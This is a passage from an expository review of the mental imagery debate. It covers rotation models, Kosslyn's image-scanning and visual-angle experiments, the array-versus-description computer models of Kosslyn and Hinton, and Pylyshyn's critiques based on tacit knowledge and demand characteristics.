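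The theorist still has to explain why the steps are small. The computer scientist Brian Funt offers one answer in *A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (1983). He wrote a program that takes two line drawings like Shepard and Metzler's and decides whether they show the same object. He assumed that the brain uses many simple processors at once. Connecting each processor to all the others would take an enormous number of connections, so he let each one communicate directly only with its neighbors and, through a shared line, with a supervisor.

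His simulation has 482 processors, which can be pictured as spread over a sphere with the object inside. Each processor covers a narrow cone running from its patch of the sphere to the center, and stores the distances at which the object's surface crosses that cone. The program first calculates the axis and angle that would line up the two objects, based on how each object's mass is distributed around its center. The supervisor then sends the axis and angle to all the processors. At every step, each processor adds a small angle to the positions of the points it holds. If a point has moved out of its cone, the processor passes it to the neighbor whose cone the point has entered. After the last step, each processor checks whether its information about the turned object matches its information about the other one.

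No step can be larger than the distance between neighboring processors, and every step takes the same time, so the total time grows in proportion to the angle, whether the object turns on the page or in depth. This linear increase comes from the limited connections between processors in Funt's model. If he had connected every processor directly to every other, each could have sent its points straight to their destination, and the time would not have depended on the angle.

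Neighboring processors deal with neighboring directions from the object's center, so an imagery theorist could fairly call the model depictive in function, and it would be wrong to call it propositional. But nothing in the machine needs to look like the object or move in a circle. The sphere only describes which processors are connected, and they could be physically located anywhere. Funt saw the program as a middle ground and said that it raised "no issue of pictures-in-the-head".

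The program wrongly predicts that size should make little or no difference. People take longer to match shapes of different sizes, and in one experiment they turned large polygons more slowly than small ones. The program also cannot slide an object sideways. And because it finishes turning the object before comparing anything, it cannot explain Pylyshyn's finding that a harder comparison slows the turning. These failures matter less than they would in a full theory of human rotation, because Funt offered the program as one way that a straight line could arise.

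The rotation effect is also hard to attribute to visual images specifically, because people blind from birth show it too. Researchers usually suppose that these people rotate an image based on touch or movement.

Pylyshyn explains many other imagery results by tacit knowledge, which is what people know, often without being able to say it, about how things would look or unfold if they saw them. On this view, people who imagine an event make it take as long as they think the real event would. He does not explain rotation this way. In *Mental imagery: In search of a theory* (2002), he calls the effect robust and says it probably would not change with people's beliefs. Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011), who studied whether beliefs can influence mental rotation, also note that he never attributed all rotation effects to tacit knowledge. He thinks the most likely explanation is that working memory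 is limited and the task demands a lot of computation, so people turn parts of a figure through small angles one after another. If he is right, the slope of the line measures a real limit on how the mind works, which would apply to a description as much as to a picture.

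## Response times for scanning and enlarging mental images

In rotation experiments, people change an image as they use it, but Kosslyn looked for evidence in images that stay still. If some parts of a mental image are further apart than others, as in a picture, people should take longer to shift their attention between distant parts than between close ones. A simple list of parts would not produce this effect, because it contains no distances.

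In Kosslyn's first scanning experiment, in 1973, people pictured objects such as a speedboat, focused on one part and then looked for another. They took longer to get from the motor to the anchor than from the motor to the porthole. But they also passed the front deck and the bow on the way to the anchor, so someone working through a list of parts would have taken longer too. In 1975, the psychologist G. Lea asked people to memorize a ring of objects and count a certain number of places from a starting point. Their times depended on how many objects they counted, not on the distance between them.

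### Separating distance from the number of things passed

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, reported four experiments designed to distinguish between the two explanations. In the first, 12 students studied three letters spaced along a line about 20 centimeters long, covered them, and pictured the line. They heard on a recording which end to focus on, and then the name of a letter. They scanned their mental image to that letter and pressed a button to show whether it was upper or lower case. The letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimeters from the starting end, with zero, one or two other letters in between, and each distance occurred equally often with each number of intervening letters.

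Response times increased with both distance and the number of letters passed. A longer distance added about the same amount of time however many letters the students passed, even when they passed none. A list that records only the order of the letters can explain why passing more letters takes longer, but not why longer distances take longer when there are no letters to pass.

For the second experiment, the researchers drew a map of an imaginary island with a hut, a tree, a rock, a well, a lake, sand and grass. These seven places formed 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. Eleven students practiced drawing the map from memory until every place was within 0.64 centimeters of its true position. They then pictured the map and focused on one place. A few seconds later they heard a word. If it named a place on the map, they imagined a black speck flying there in a straight line, as fast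 as it could go while remaining visible, and pressed a button when it arrived.

The average times for the 21 pairs rose linearly with distance on the map, with a correlation of 0.97, and none of the students said they had guessed the hypothesis. But the researchers had asked them to imagine a speck moving across the map. Anyone who imagines a speck moving at a steady speed will take longer to imagine a longer trip, whatever the format of their mental map.

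The third experiment left out the speck. One group of 11 students focused on a place and then decided as quickly as possible whether the second word named a place on the map, without having to consult the image. They answered faster than the students who had imagined the speck, and their times barely correlated with distance (0.09). Another 11 students "zoomed in" on the first place until it filled the whole image and the rest of the island was out of view. They had to see the second place before answering, but nobody told them to scan to it. Their times still correlated with distance (0.89).

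The zoomed-in group's instructions did not mention movement, so its results are better evidence than the speck group's. However, the zoomed-in students were not significantly slower than those who had imagined the speck, even though enlarging the map should have put the places further apart in the image. Kosslyn and colleagues suggested that this was because imagining a speck takes extra effort, or because the two groups scanned at different speeds.

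In the fourth experiment, the same people therefore formed images of different sizes. Sixteen students studied simple faces whose eyes were at one of three heights above the mouth. After covering the drawing, they heard whether to picture the face at full size, at half size, or so large that only the mouth was in view. They focused on the mouth, heard "light" or "dark", and glanced up in the image to check whether the eyes matched the word. They took longer when the eyes were further from the mouth and when the image was larger. Because they learned the size only after covering the drawing, they could not have memorized the large and small faces differently.

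However, response times did not increase in proportion to the intended size of the image. When the word matched the eyes, each additional 2.54 centimeters on the drawing added an average of 109 milliseconds at half size, so it should have added about 218 at full size. The data did not fit these predictions, or predictions that assumed people had halved the area of the face instead of its length. The average of the two sets of predictions did fit, and the researchers proposed that people had compromised between the two ways of shrinking a face. They had no reason to expect this before seeing the data. When the word did not match the eyes, the effect of distance did not increase with image size at all.

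### Small images and images that overflow

In six experiments, Kosslyn found that people took longer to find a part of an imagined animal when they pictured the animal small, just as small details are harder to see in a small picture. In some of these experiments, he controlled the size by asking people to picture a second animal beside the first. A rabbit pictured in proportion takes up little of the image beside an elephant but most of it beside a fly, and people took longer to find the rabbit's ears when it was beside the elephant. The result reversed when they pictured animals next to huge flies or tiny elephants, so the animal's imagined size mattered rather than which animal was beside it.

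The amount of detail in the rest of the image also affected response times. People found an animal's parts faster when they pictured it beside a 4-cell grid than beside a 16-cell grid. They also took longer to form large images than small ones, presumably because they had more to fill in.

Kosslyn then looked for a limit on how large an image could be, using a method he and his colleagues described in 1979. People pictured an object far away and imagined walking toward it until it no longer fitted in the image. They then estimated how far away it seemed, either in words or by placing a tripod at that distance from a blank wall. Larger objects seemed further away at that point. In five experiments, the correlation between the object's length and the estimated distance ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

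These estimates give a visual angle, which is how much of the field of view an object takes up:

```
angle = 2 × arctan(size / (2 × distance))
```

If images overflow at a fixed angle, the distance at which an object overflows must grow in proportion to its size. With an angle of 20°, for example, a rabbit half a meter long would overflow at about 1.4 meters and an elephant 3 meters long at about 8.5 meters. When people pictured drawings they had just seen, the angle stayed roughly constant. When they pictured animals from their names alone, it was sometimes smaller for larger animals. Kosslyn obtained similar angles by timing people as they scanned the longest line they could picture, and by asking them to show the size of an image with their hands. He published this work as *Measuring the visual angle of the mind's eye* (1978).

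### A medium with extent and grain

Kosslyn concluded that people form images in a medium that has a limited extent, so that large images overflow it, and a grain, which limits how fine a detail it can hold. In a coarse grid, for example, a rabbit 40 cells tall can have clearly shaped ears, while the ears of a rabbit four cells tall might be a single cell. A person would have to enlarge the smaller rabbit to find its ears, and people often reported zooming in. Kosslyn called this medium the visual buffer, and he and Steven Shwartz later simulated it as an array of cells.

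The theory's main attraction is that one medium explains results from several quite different tasks. But the results do not show whether the limits belong to the medium or to the processes that read it. Kosslyn acknowledged in 1975 that a display of limited size was indistinguishable from a "mind's eye" that could take in only part of a larger display.

It was also unclear whether people scan by moving their attention across a still image or by moving the image while their attention stays fixed. Kosslyn and colleagues preferred the second explanation, with new parts of the scene appearing at one edge as the image moves. Many people say they can scan all the way around an imagined room, which should be impossible if the image is still and has edges. A moving image would also explain how the students who had zoomed in could scan to places that were out of view.

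### The same times from a description

A list of propositions can contain distances as well as order. Suppose someone stores the hut and the well as

```
AT(HUT, 2, 3)
AT(WELL, 10, 9)
```

with positions in centimeters. The two places are 10 centimeters apart. A process that starts from the hut's position and changes the numbers by one centimeter at a time will reach the well in 10 steps. If each step takes 50 milliseconds, the trip takes half a second, and a trip of 5 centimeters takes half as long. Seven such propositions are enough to produce 21 different scanning times.

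The process works in small steps, as in Anderson's propositional account of rotation, but again neither format requires this. For example, a computer can usually read a distant cell of an array as quickly as a nearby one.

Kosslyn had considered a clumsier alternative, a network with empty entries, or "dummy nodes", between the places, with more of them for longer distances. Kosslyn and colleagues argued that the students who answered without consulting their images ruled this out, because people working through a network should have taken longer over longer distances in that condition too. This argument holds only if those students used the same network. They only had to know whether a word was on the map, so they could have checked it against a plain list of seven names, and Kosslyn and colleagues supposed that people can keep a list alongside an image. The result therefore shows that distance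 matters when people scan, but it does not establish what they are scanning.

Anderson proposed that people activate fewer propositions about an object when they picture it small, so they are less likely to have the right one ready when asked about a detail such as a rabbit's ears. Picturing the object beside a complex one would have the same effect if people can keep only so many propositions active at once. Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that this was ad hoc, since a propositional theory gives no reason to expect fewer propositions for a small image. Anderson answered that the assumption about the grain of images was just as ad hoc, because one could equally have supposed that smaller images have finer grain. His explanation of the complexity effect had some independent support, because his theory of memory already limited the number of active propositions for unrelated reasons.

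Kosslyn and colleagues tested a propositional account in which people activate properties from a list, starting with the strongest associations. People associate cats more strongly with claws than with heads, even though the claws are smaller, so if the account were right, they should find the claws first. They did verify the claws faster when nobody asked them to use imagery, but they found the head faster when they looked for the parts on an image. A propositional theorist can still say that people told to form an image activate the largest parts first. That would fit the results, but the importance of size comes from the theory this explanation is meant to replace, whereas Kosslyn expected the result because he thought images had grain.

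Two stored numbers, the object's size and its imagined distance, are enough to explain the overflow results. A person could report an overflow whenever the size is too large relative to the distance. A theorist who proposes this would have to choose the limit to fit the data, but so would one who proposes a display of a certain width. People also know from experience that an elephant fills their view from further away than a rabbit does.

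### Scanning in imagery and in perception

If images share a medium with perception, people should scan mental images and visible objects in similar ways. Borst and Kosslyn (2008), in *Visual Mental Imagery and Visual Perception*, tested this with a task that Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker had introduced in 1982. People see a few dots, which then disappear. An arrow appears, and they decide whether it points to where one of the dots was. They take longer when the dot is further from the arrow, although nobody tells them to scan. Borst and Kosslyn did ask people to visualize the dots.

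In their first experiment, 36 people each did three versions of the task, with arrows between 1.5 and 9 centimeters from the dots. In the imagery version, a pattern of lines briefly covered the screen after the dots disappeared, to erase any visual trace of them. In the second version, the dots stayed in view. In the third, the dots and the arrow appeared together for only a quarter of a second, so people had to use the iconic image, the visual trace that lasts for a few hundred milliseconds after a display disappears.

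The second experiment, with 36 new people, made it harder to use the wrong kind of memory in each version. In the imagery version, people learned the dots beforehand and did not see them again during the task. In the iconic version, the dots changed on every trial within a block, and the arrow appeared only after the dots had disappeared. The table shows how much time each additional centimeter added.

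| What people scanned | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Mental image | 16 ms | 25 ms |
| Dots in view | 17 ms | not tested |
| Iconic image | 14 ms | 12 ms |

The three scanning rates in the first experiment did not differ significantly. People who scanned quickly in one version tended to scan quickly in the others, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.70. In the second experiment, people scanned the mental image only half as fast as the iconic image, but the correlation between their two rates was 0.85. General quickness does not explain this well, because the time people needed apart from scanning correlated at only 0.43 between the tasks and was unrelated to how fast they scanned.

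Pylyshyn attributed the scanning effect to tacit knowledge of how long it takes to look across a real scene. Borst and Kosslyn replied that nobody has everyday experience of scanning an iconic image, so people would not know how long it should take. This argument is reasonable for the iconic task, but people could still have relied on tacit knowledge when they scanned the mental image.

The matching rates are good evidence that people scan what they see and what they imagine using the same process, but weaker evidence about format, because the two camps also disagreed about the format of perception. Borst and Kosslyn partly avoided this problem by using iconic images, which arise so early in vision that few people would call them descriptions. However, a single process for shifting attention might work on both an iconic image and a list of positions.

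The slower scanning in the second experiment leaves the same uncertainty. Borst and Kosslyn thought that images from long-term memory might have the same format but poorer quality, which would slow scanning, or that the representation or the process might be different. They doubted that people scan images in the earliest visual areas of the brain. Those areas devote more space to the center of the visual field than to its edges, so moving across them at a steady speed would not produce a steady rate of scanning across the scene. They thought a region later in visual processing, in the parietal lobe, was more likely to hold the layout that people scan.

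## Computer models of the image as an array or a description

If people scan and enlarge mental images in a medium with extent and grain, it should be possible to build such a medium and test whether it behaves as people do. Kosslyn and Shwartz tried this with a computer program, described in *Visual images as spatial representations in active memory* (1978). Geoffrey Hinton replied that the program's central component, an array of cells, was unnecessary because a richer kind of description could serve the same purpose.

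### Files, an array and procedures

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) explain that the program has two kinds of long-term file for each object. One records how the object looks, as a list of points. The other contains facts in propositional form, such as which parts the object has, where each part attaches, how to recognize it, and roughly how big the object is. The model therefore includes propositions, but it is an imagery model because the program uses the files to fill in cells of an array. The array simulates the visual buffer, which on Kosslyn's theory people also use when they see. The array is sharpest in the middle and fades toward the edges, and anything drawn on it disappears unless the program keeps refreshing it.

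To form an image of a chair, the program first draws the basic shape with a procedure called PICTURE. It then looks up the chair's parts and finds that a cushion goes flush on the seat. A procedure called FIND searches the array for the pattern of points that makes up a seat, and another, called PUT, works out the cushion's size and position. PICTURE then draws the cushion. If the image is too small for FIND to locate the seat, the program leaves the cushion out. The program therefore forms small images faster than large ones but has more trouble finding parts on the small ones, and people show both effects.

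Kosslyn and his coworkers had evidence that people also build images from separate units. People took longer to picture an animal if they had studied its parts on five separate pages than if they had seen it whole. In another experiment, people saw a block of 18 letters, and after it was gone the experimenter called it either "three rows of six" or "six columns of three". When they later pictured the block, those who had heard "six columns of three" took longer. Since everyone had seen the same letters, the description must have affected how they built the image.

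### A flag on a 5 by 5 grid

Suppose the file for a flag on a pole contains four points:

```
(0, 0°)   (1, 90°)   (2, 90°)   (2.24, 63°)
```

The first number is the distance from the center, in cells. The second is the angle, measured counterclockwise from a line pointing right. PICTURE puts each point in the nearest cell, which gives the first grid below. To draw the flag smaller, it first multiplies every distance by 0.4, and to draw it rotated 90° clockwise, it first subtracts 90° from every angle.

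```
full size      small          turned 90°
. . # # .      . . . . .      . . . . .
. . # . .      . . # . .      . . . . .
. . # . .      . . # . .      . . # # #
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . #
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
```

In the small version, the flag merges with the top of the pole. If FIND looks for a filled cell to the right of the pole's top, it succeeds on the first grid and fails on the second. The program then has to call ZOOM, which moves the points outward and adds detail from the files as space opens up. SCAN slides the whole picture until the part of interest is at the center, which for the flag means one cell left and two cells down. ROTATE moves the points around a pivot.

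These three procedures work in small steps, so larger changes take longer. The program can also erase the image and draw a new one at the required size or angle, as PICTURE did for the second and third grids. Kosslyn and colleagues called this a "blink" transformation, and it should take the same time whatever the size of the change. Early results suggested that people can do both. They scanned short distances faster by moving gradually, but beyond a certain distance they were faster if they let the image go and formed a new one.

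This fits the model but also makes it harder to refute. In a commentary published with the 1979 paper, Pylyshyn objected that the blink was a free parameter. If response times rise with distance, the theorist can say that people shifted the image, and if the times don't rise, that people blinked. The theorist can answer this objection only by saying in advance which method people will use.

### What makes the array depictive

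A computer does not store a 5 by 5 array as a square. It might put the 25 cells in a single row of memory, with the cell in row i and column j at position

```
5 × (i − 1) + j
```

The top of the pole is then at position 3 and the cell just below it at position 8. Positions 5 and 6 are next to each other in memory but represent cells at opposite edges of the picture.

Kosslyn's definition of depiction, which Pylyshyn quotes from a 1994 book, allows for this. The points of a depictive representation can lie in a "functional" space rather than a physical one, meaning that other processes read and use them as if some were close together, some far apart and some in a line. Within that space, parts and distances correspond to those of the object, and empty space is represented too. A depiction cannot show a shape without also giving it a size and an orientation. Each grid above shows the flag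 at one size and one angle, whereas the proposition ATTACHED(FLAG, POLE) is true at any size and any angle.

Pylyshyn doubts that these properties distinguish a special format. He notes that any representation built from parts can have parts that correspond to parts of the object. He also thinks the task may explain why some features seem compulsory. Nobody can imagine a melody without imagining its notes, but that follows from what a melody is. Similarly, someone who pictures the second letter of the alphabet has to choose between B and b, because the task is to imagine what they would see.

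In *Imagery, Mental*, Rollins (2005) recounts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people can imagine a striped tiger without giving it a definite number of stripes, which a picture cannot do. Ned Block answered that pictures can omit such details too, for instance through blur. A coarse array could blur the stripes but could not leave out how large the tiger appears, so Dennett's argument is weaker against Kosslyn's point about size and orientation than against a general claim that images are as definite as photographs.

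### Whether a functional space explains anything

Pylyshyn's main objection is that nothing about an array makes a program treat it as a space. A computer can read distant cells as easily as neighboring ones, so a program visits the cells in between only if the programmer wrote a rule requiring it. The programmer could just as well add a rule to a list of place names, so that a program going from HUT to WELL must pass through every name between them. Pylyshyn accepts that this rule would be ad hoc, but says that the rule for the array is just as ad hoc.

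If the array stands in for a real surface, scanning a greater distance takes longer because anything that crosses a surface at a steady speed needs more time to go further. But this explanation requires an actual surface in the brain, which the functional definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Pylyshyn thinks imagery theorists switch between the two readings, using a real surface to explain the scanning times while claiming only a functional one. In 1979, he wrote that no law of nature makes it slower to go between representations of distant places, since "my pocket calculator would be a counterexample".

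Kosslyn and colleagues replied that this standard would rule out many respectable theories. Niels Bohr modeled the atom on the solar system, and nobody objects that only a real solar system has small bodies orbiting a large one. This comparison supports their case less than they thought. Bohr's model did not need a sun because electrical attraction, rather than gravity, kept the electrons in orbit. An imagery theory without the surface likewise needs something else to explain why people pass through the places in between.

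They did offer sensible reasons for working in small steps. A person who changes an image gradually can stop as soon as it looks right, without calculating the exact change beforehand. Small steps should also introduce less distortion, and any distortion should be easier to clean up. However, a mind that updated the numbers in a description would have much the same reasons for working in small steps, so these reasons do little to show that the steps take place in an array.

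Kosslyn, William Thompson and Giorgio Ganis gave a different answer in their 2002 reply to Pylyshyn. They argued that theorists cannot freely choose the rules for interpreting a representation in the brain, because the connections between areas determine how later areas process signals from earlier ones. If an early visual area is laid out as a map and later areas preserve that layout, the rule is part of the anatomy. This would answer the charge that theorists simply stipulate the rules, but it requires giving up the idea, defended in the 1979 paper, that psychologists can explain imagery without mentioning the brain.

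The philosopher Kim Sterelny reached a similar verdict much earlier, in *The Imagery Debate* (1986). He argued that a depictive representation in the brain makes sense in principle, but that Kosslyn had not given a satisfactory account of depiction. In his view, Kosslyn's computer model made the picture theory intelligible but took away its power to explain. That seems right about the array alone. The complete model is still useful, because once its grain and extent are fixed for one task, they have consequences for others.

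### Hinton's structural descriptions

In *Imagery without arrays*, another of the 1979 commentaries, Hinton proposed a network in which nodes represent objects and their parts, and labeled links represent spatial relations in three dimensions. His proposal differs from both Pylyshyn's and Kosslyn's. According to Rollins, Hinton thought that imagery needs no special medium but uses a special format with its own operations.

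The important addition is viewpoint. Each object in the network has its own axes, such as top to bottom and front to back, and the network locates the object's parts relative to those axes. These relations stay the same when the viewer moves. To form an image, a person adds a second kind of relation, which specifies where an object is and how it is turned relative to the viewer. For the flag, the two kinds might be:

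```
object:     the flag is at the top of the pole, on its right
viewpoint:  the pole is upright, 3 meters straight ahead
```

Together they imply where the flag is relative to the viewer. In a scene with several objects, a person can work out each object's position from the chosen viewpoint, then compare two of them to find a relation that the description never stated. Kosslyn had wanted the array partly for this purpose. Hinton pointed out that filling in an array requires first knowing where everything is relative to the viewer, and argued that this information is enough to draw the inferences without the array.

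Hinton also explained why people zoom in. Suppose every stored position can be off by 0.1 units. If two parts are 2 units apart, the distance between them can be wrong by at most 0.2, or 10 percent. If the person imagines the object at a tenth of that size, the parts are only 0.2 units apart, and the error can be as large as the distance. Enlarging the image reduces the relative error. Hinton's model therefore predicts that details will be harder to make out in small images, because its numbers have limited precision. Kosslyn's model predicts the same, because its array has a limited number of cells.

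### A cube on one corner

Hinton thought people's difficulties with imagery were better evidence for descriptions. His best-known example is in *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery* (Hinton, 1979). A person pictures a wire cube resting on a table, then imagines tilting it until it stands on one corner with the opposite corner directly above. The person marks the top corner with a finger and tries to point to the others.

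Most people find this extremely hard. A common answer is four corners, arranged in a square halfway up. But a cube has eight corners, so six remain between the top and the bottom. If the bottom corner has coordinates (0, 0, 0) and the top one (1, 1, 1), each corner's height, as a fraction of the total, is

```
height = (x + y + z) / 3
```

Three corners have a single 1 among their coordinates and are a third of the way up. The other three have two 1s and are two thirds of the way up.

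Hinton explains this by proposing that people divide a complex object into parts, each with its own important directions. They normally think of a cube as a square top and a square bottom joined by four upright edges, so the important directions run along the edges. When the cube stands on one corner, none of these directions is vertical. People can also describe the cube as three edges spreading down from the top corner, three spreading up from the bottom corner, and a zigzag of six edges around the middle. That description makes the positions of the corners much easier to work out.

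If people held the cube in mind as a set of points and rotated them, they should place all eight corners correctly, however they first thought of the cube. Their mistake in placing the corners is therefore good evidence that descriptions guide this kind of imagining. It is weaker evidence against an array, because Kosslyn's program also builds its images from stored descriptions, and a faulty description would produce a faulty image.

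Hinton also gave a two-dimensional example. Two overlapping triangles, one pointing up and one pointing down, can form the same lines as two overlapping parallelograms. People who think of the figure as triangles can easily imagine pulling the triangles apart, but find it hard to imagine pulling the parallelograms apart. People also have trouble finding the parallelograms at all. Kosslyn and colleagues explained this by saying that parts of the image drawn at different moments have faded by different amounts, so a shape that cuts across them is hard to see. This would explain the difficulty while keeping the array, but it depends on a rate of fading that they did not measure in this task.

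### Results that divide the two models

Neither model is clearly better at explaining why rotation takes time. Hinton accepted that people's representations pass through intermediate orientations, as Davies (2006) notes in a summary of the cube paper. He could describe this as a gradual change in the numbers that give an object's orientation, but he admitted that he did not know why gradual changes should be easier than sudden ones. Kosslyn's array has a further problem, because it is flat and people rotate objects in depth about as fast as they rotate them on the page. Kosslyn and colleagues suggested that people carry out rotation in depth on the long-term files. If so, the array does not explain why response time rises in a straight line with the angle of rotation in depth, and it is less clear that it explains the same pattern for flat rotations.

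They also asked why people rotate anything if Hinton is right. A description based on an object's own axes should be the same at every angle, so people could compare two shapes directly. In an array, a tilted shape fills different cells from an upright one and has to be turned before it can match. This is a difficulty for Hinton's account, but the array account predicts too much rotation, since people seem to turn tilted letters only to check for mirror images, not to name them. That pattern would make sense if their descriptions recorded which parts an object has and how they connect, but not whether the object is mirror-reversed.

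Other results fit the array more naturally. Janice Keenan and Robert Moore found in 1979 that people remembered objects worse when other things in the image concealed them. Hinton had seen no reason to think that people work out which lines would be hidden when they form an image, as they would have to when drawing a flat picture. He could add to the description that an object is hidden, but nothing in his theory predicted that this would affect memory.

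Kosslyn and colleagues thought the effect of size on rotation was the hardest result for Hinton to explain. Shwartz found that people rotate large images more slowly than small ones of the same complexity. An object's size doesn't change when it turns on the page, so a process that updates only its orientation should take equally long at any size. In the program, a larger image covers more cells, and ROTATE must process all of them at every step. But the program predicts slower rotation for larger images only if it processes the cells one after another. If every cell had its own processor, as Hinton suggested, size should make no more difference in an array than it does in Funt's model.

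## Experiments that change instructions and expectations

Kosslyn and Hinton disagreed about arrays, but both assumed that response times reveal how the mind stores and changes an image. The times might instead depend on what people know, or on what they think the experimenter wants. People know that looking across a large map takes longer than looking across a small one, so they may take longer when they imagine doing it. Pylyshyn attributed many imagery results to such tacit knowledge. Other psychologists suspected demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest to participants what result the experimenter hopes for. People who respond to these cues are trying to be helpful, whereas people who draw on tacit knowledge are only following the instructions. Evidence against one explanation therefore does not necessarily count against the other.

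### Imagining as pretending to see

On Pylyshyn's account, imagining an event means reproducing, as far as one can, what it would be like to see or hear it. An imagined performance of the Minute Waltz should therefore last about a minute. If it lasted ten seconds, we would conclude that the person had not followed the instructions, so neither result would show how the mind stores music.

What people imagine also depends on their beliefs about the world. When someone pictures water pouring into a jar full of sugar, whether the jar overflows depends on whether the person thinks it would. Pylyshyn also describes unpublished experiments by Ian Howard, who dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Real rings speed up as they fall,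 and their weight makes almost no difference. People can evidently time an event they cannot see by relying on false beliefs about it.

Pylyshyn's best-known example involves colored filters. To work out what color a yellow filter and a blue filter make together (green), most people picture them overlapping. Kosslyn argued in 1981 that the color they see in the image comes from how the imagery medium encodes colors. Pylyshyn answered that anyone can imagine the overlap as any color they like, and that people who don't know how filters combine usually get the color wrong.

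However, some people report one color when they picture the filters and another when they simply answer the question. If both answers came from the same knowledge, they should match. Pylyshyn replied that people can access their knowledge in different ways, or not bother to use it. Someone who imagines a teacher writing "759 + 356 =" on a blackboard, and then the next thing the teacher writes, might work out 1,115 or picture any number that comes to mind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can explain matching answers by shared knowledge and conflicting ones by differences in how people use it.

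Pylyshyn put some limits on what counts as tacit knowledge. It has to be knowledge of how things would look, rather than of how the brain works or how imagery experiments turn out. It must also combine with people's other beliefs and goals, and affect more than one narrow task.

### A box that sends pulses

Pylyshyn used an imaginary box to show how a regular pattern of behavior can mislead someone about its cause. The box sends out long and short pulses. Someone who records them for long enough will notice that a pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short pulse, except after two long-short pairs, when the order reverses. An engineer might open the box to look for the circuit responsible, but there isn't one. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which the relevant letters are

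```
I   short short
E   short
C   long short long short
```

The pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the same box sent German words, in which "ei" is very common, the pattern would no longer hold, even though the wiring would be the same.

Pylyshyn thinks that many imagery results resemble the pulses. Scanning times increase with distance, but he thinks this is because longer distances take longer to cross in the world people are imagining. He calls the mind's equivalent of the wiring its cognitive architecture, meaning the properties that don't change directly when a person learns a fact or adopts a goal. The format of mental images would be part of this architecture, so an experiment can reveal the format only if the architecture, rather than knowledge, produces the result.

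### Changing what people believe

To find out which of the two produces a result, Pylyshyn proposed changing people's beliefs or their understanding of the task. If the result changes in a way that makes sense given the new belief, it is cognitively penetrable. For example, a person who learns how colored filters combine should start to imagine the overlap as green. Tiredness might also change someone's performance in an imagery experiment, but not by giving them a reason to answer differently.

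An effect must resist changes in belief to be attributed to fixed mental architecture, but this resistance is not sufficient evidence. For example, people often keep a belief after someone tells them it is false, and phobias can survive repeated reassurance.

Even if the mechanism is fixed, it may have nothing to do with imagery. People who watch a moving object and then recall where it stopped tend to place it too far along its path. Jennifer Freyd and Ronald Finke attributed this error to the imagery system in 1984, and parts of the error seem to resist changes in belief. But Pylyshyn points out that people see moving objects slightly ahead of where they are, so some of the error may arise in vision.

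A penetrable result is not conclusive either, as another of Pylyshyn's examples shows. Suppose the visual system has a fixed detector for red. People looking for their car in a parking lot use the detector only if they believe the car is red, so their search depends on their beliefs even though the detector does not. In the same way, people might have a picture-like medium with fixed properties and use it only when a task seems to call for it.

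### Lights and compass directions

In 1981, Pylyshyn reported finding no effect of distance in two experiments in which people used an imagined map. For the first, he and Liam Bannon mounted a real map on a board with a light at each place. People practiced switching the lights, and whenever one came on, the previous one went out. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights.

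Critics objected that nobody had asked these people to scan, so of course distance made no difference. Pylyshyn agreed that the result was obvious and said this was his point. People can imagine a spot crossing the map quickly, slowly or with a detour, or one light replacing another. The times will depend on what they choose to imagine. The lights experiment shows that people can move around an imagined map without scanning it, but Kosslyn's program could already do that by erasing one image and drawing another.

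In the second experiment, people focused on one place on the map, heard the name of another, and gave the direction of the first place from the second as a position on a clock face. Someone who started at the tower and then heard "tree" might have to answer "two o'clock". Distance again had no effect on how long they took. In the 1978 map experiments by Kosslyn and colleagues, distance had also made little difference when people only had to know whether a place was on the map. Giving a direction, however, requires knowing where both places are.

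This is a problem for Kosslyn's later claim that people can control how fast they scan an image but cannot eliminate the effect of distance. It is less of a problem for the idea of a spatial medium, because people might have formed a new image centered on the second place, or spent so long working out the direction that a small effect of distance was hard to detect.

Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that people had used the same image with a different process. He accepted that this was possible, but asked what the medium explains if the choice of process determines whether distance matters. His objection is fair against a theorist who chooses the process after seeing the results, but not against one who could predict when people will scan.

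Pylyshyn also doubted that people scan smoothly even when they try to. After his experiments, many participants said they had not noticed the places in between. In 1999, he and Jonathan Cohen reported that people are poor at judging where an imagined moving object is when nothing is visible along its path. If people were watching a speck cross an inner display, they should have been able to see where it was.

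### What experimenters expect

Demand characteristics are a risk in any experiment on people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments*, Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people usually want to help the experimenter and are often good at guessing how. Kosslyn often asked people afterwards what they thought an experiment was about and excluded those who had guessed. This helps, but a hunch can affect people's behavior even when it is too vague for them to describe, and those who did guess may not admit it if they realize the experimenter would prefer that they hadn't.

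Richman, Mitchell and Reznick argued in 1979 that demand characteristics could affect mental scanning. Course material from FutureLearn, an online education company, describes an experiment in which some people learned a map that labeled the distance between two landmarks as 20 miles, while others read 80 miles for the same two landmarks. Scanning times depended on the labels instead of the distance on the page. Changing a label does not change the distance in a picture of the map, so this result is hard to explain if people simply scan such a picture. But it does not separate the two objections, because the labels may have suggested what the experimenter was looking for or led people to imagine a longer trip.

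Margaret Intons-Peterson tested experimenters' expectations more directly in 1983. She used three tasks: scanning an imagined map, mentally rotating a figure, and a task that Finke and Howard Kurtzman had used to measure the field of view in imagery. Each task had one version that called for imagery and another in which people could see the objects. She led half of the assistants who ran the sessions to expect better performance with imagery and the other half to expect better performance with visible objects. The assistants had to read the instructions from identical scripts and keep their expectations to themselves, yet people did better in whichever version their assistant expected them to. Videotapes eventually showed that the assistants had read the instructions more slowly and clearly for the version they expected to go better.

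Jolicoeur and Kosslyn (1985), in *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, replied that people in Intons-Peterson's map task still took longer to scan longer distances, whatever their assistant believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the rotation effect also remained. This is a good reply to the claim that Intons-Peterson explained away the scanning effect. But her assistants had false expectations about imagery and perception, not about distance, so her experiment shows that subtle cues can change how well people do overall but leaves open whether such cues could also produce the increase with distance.

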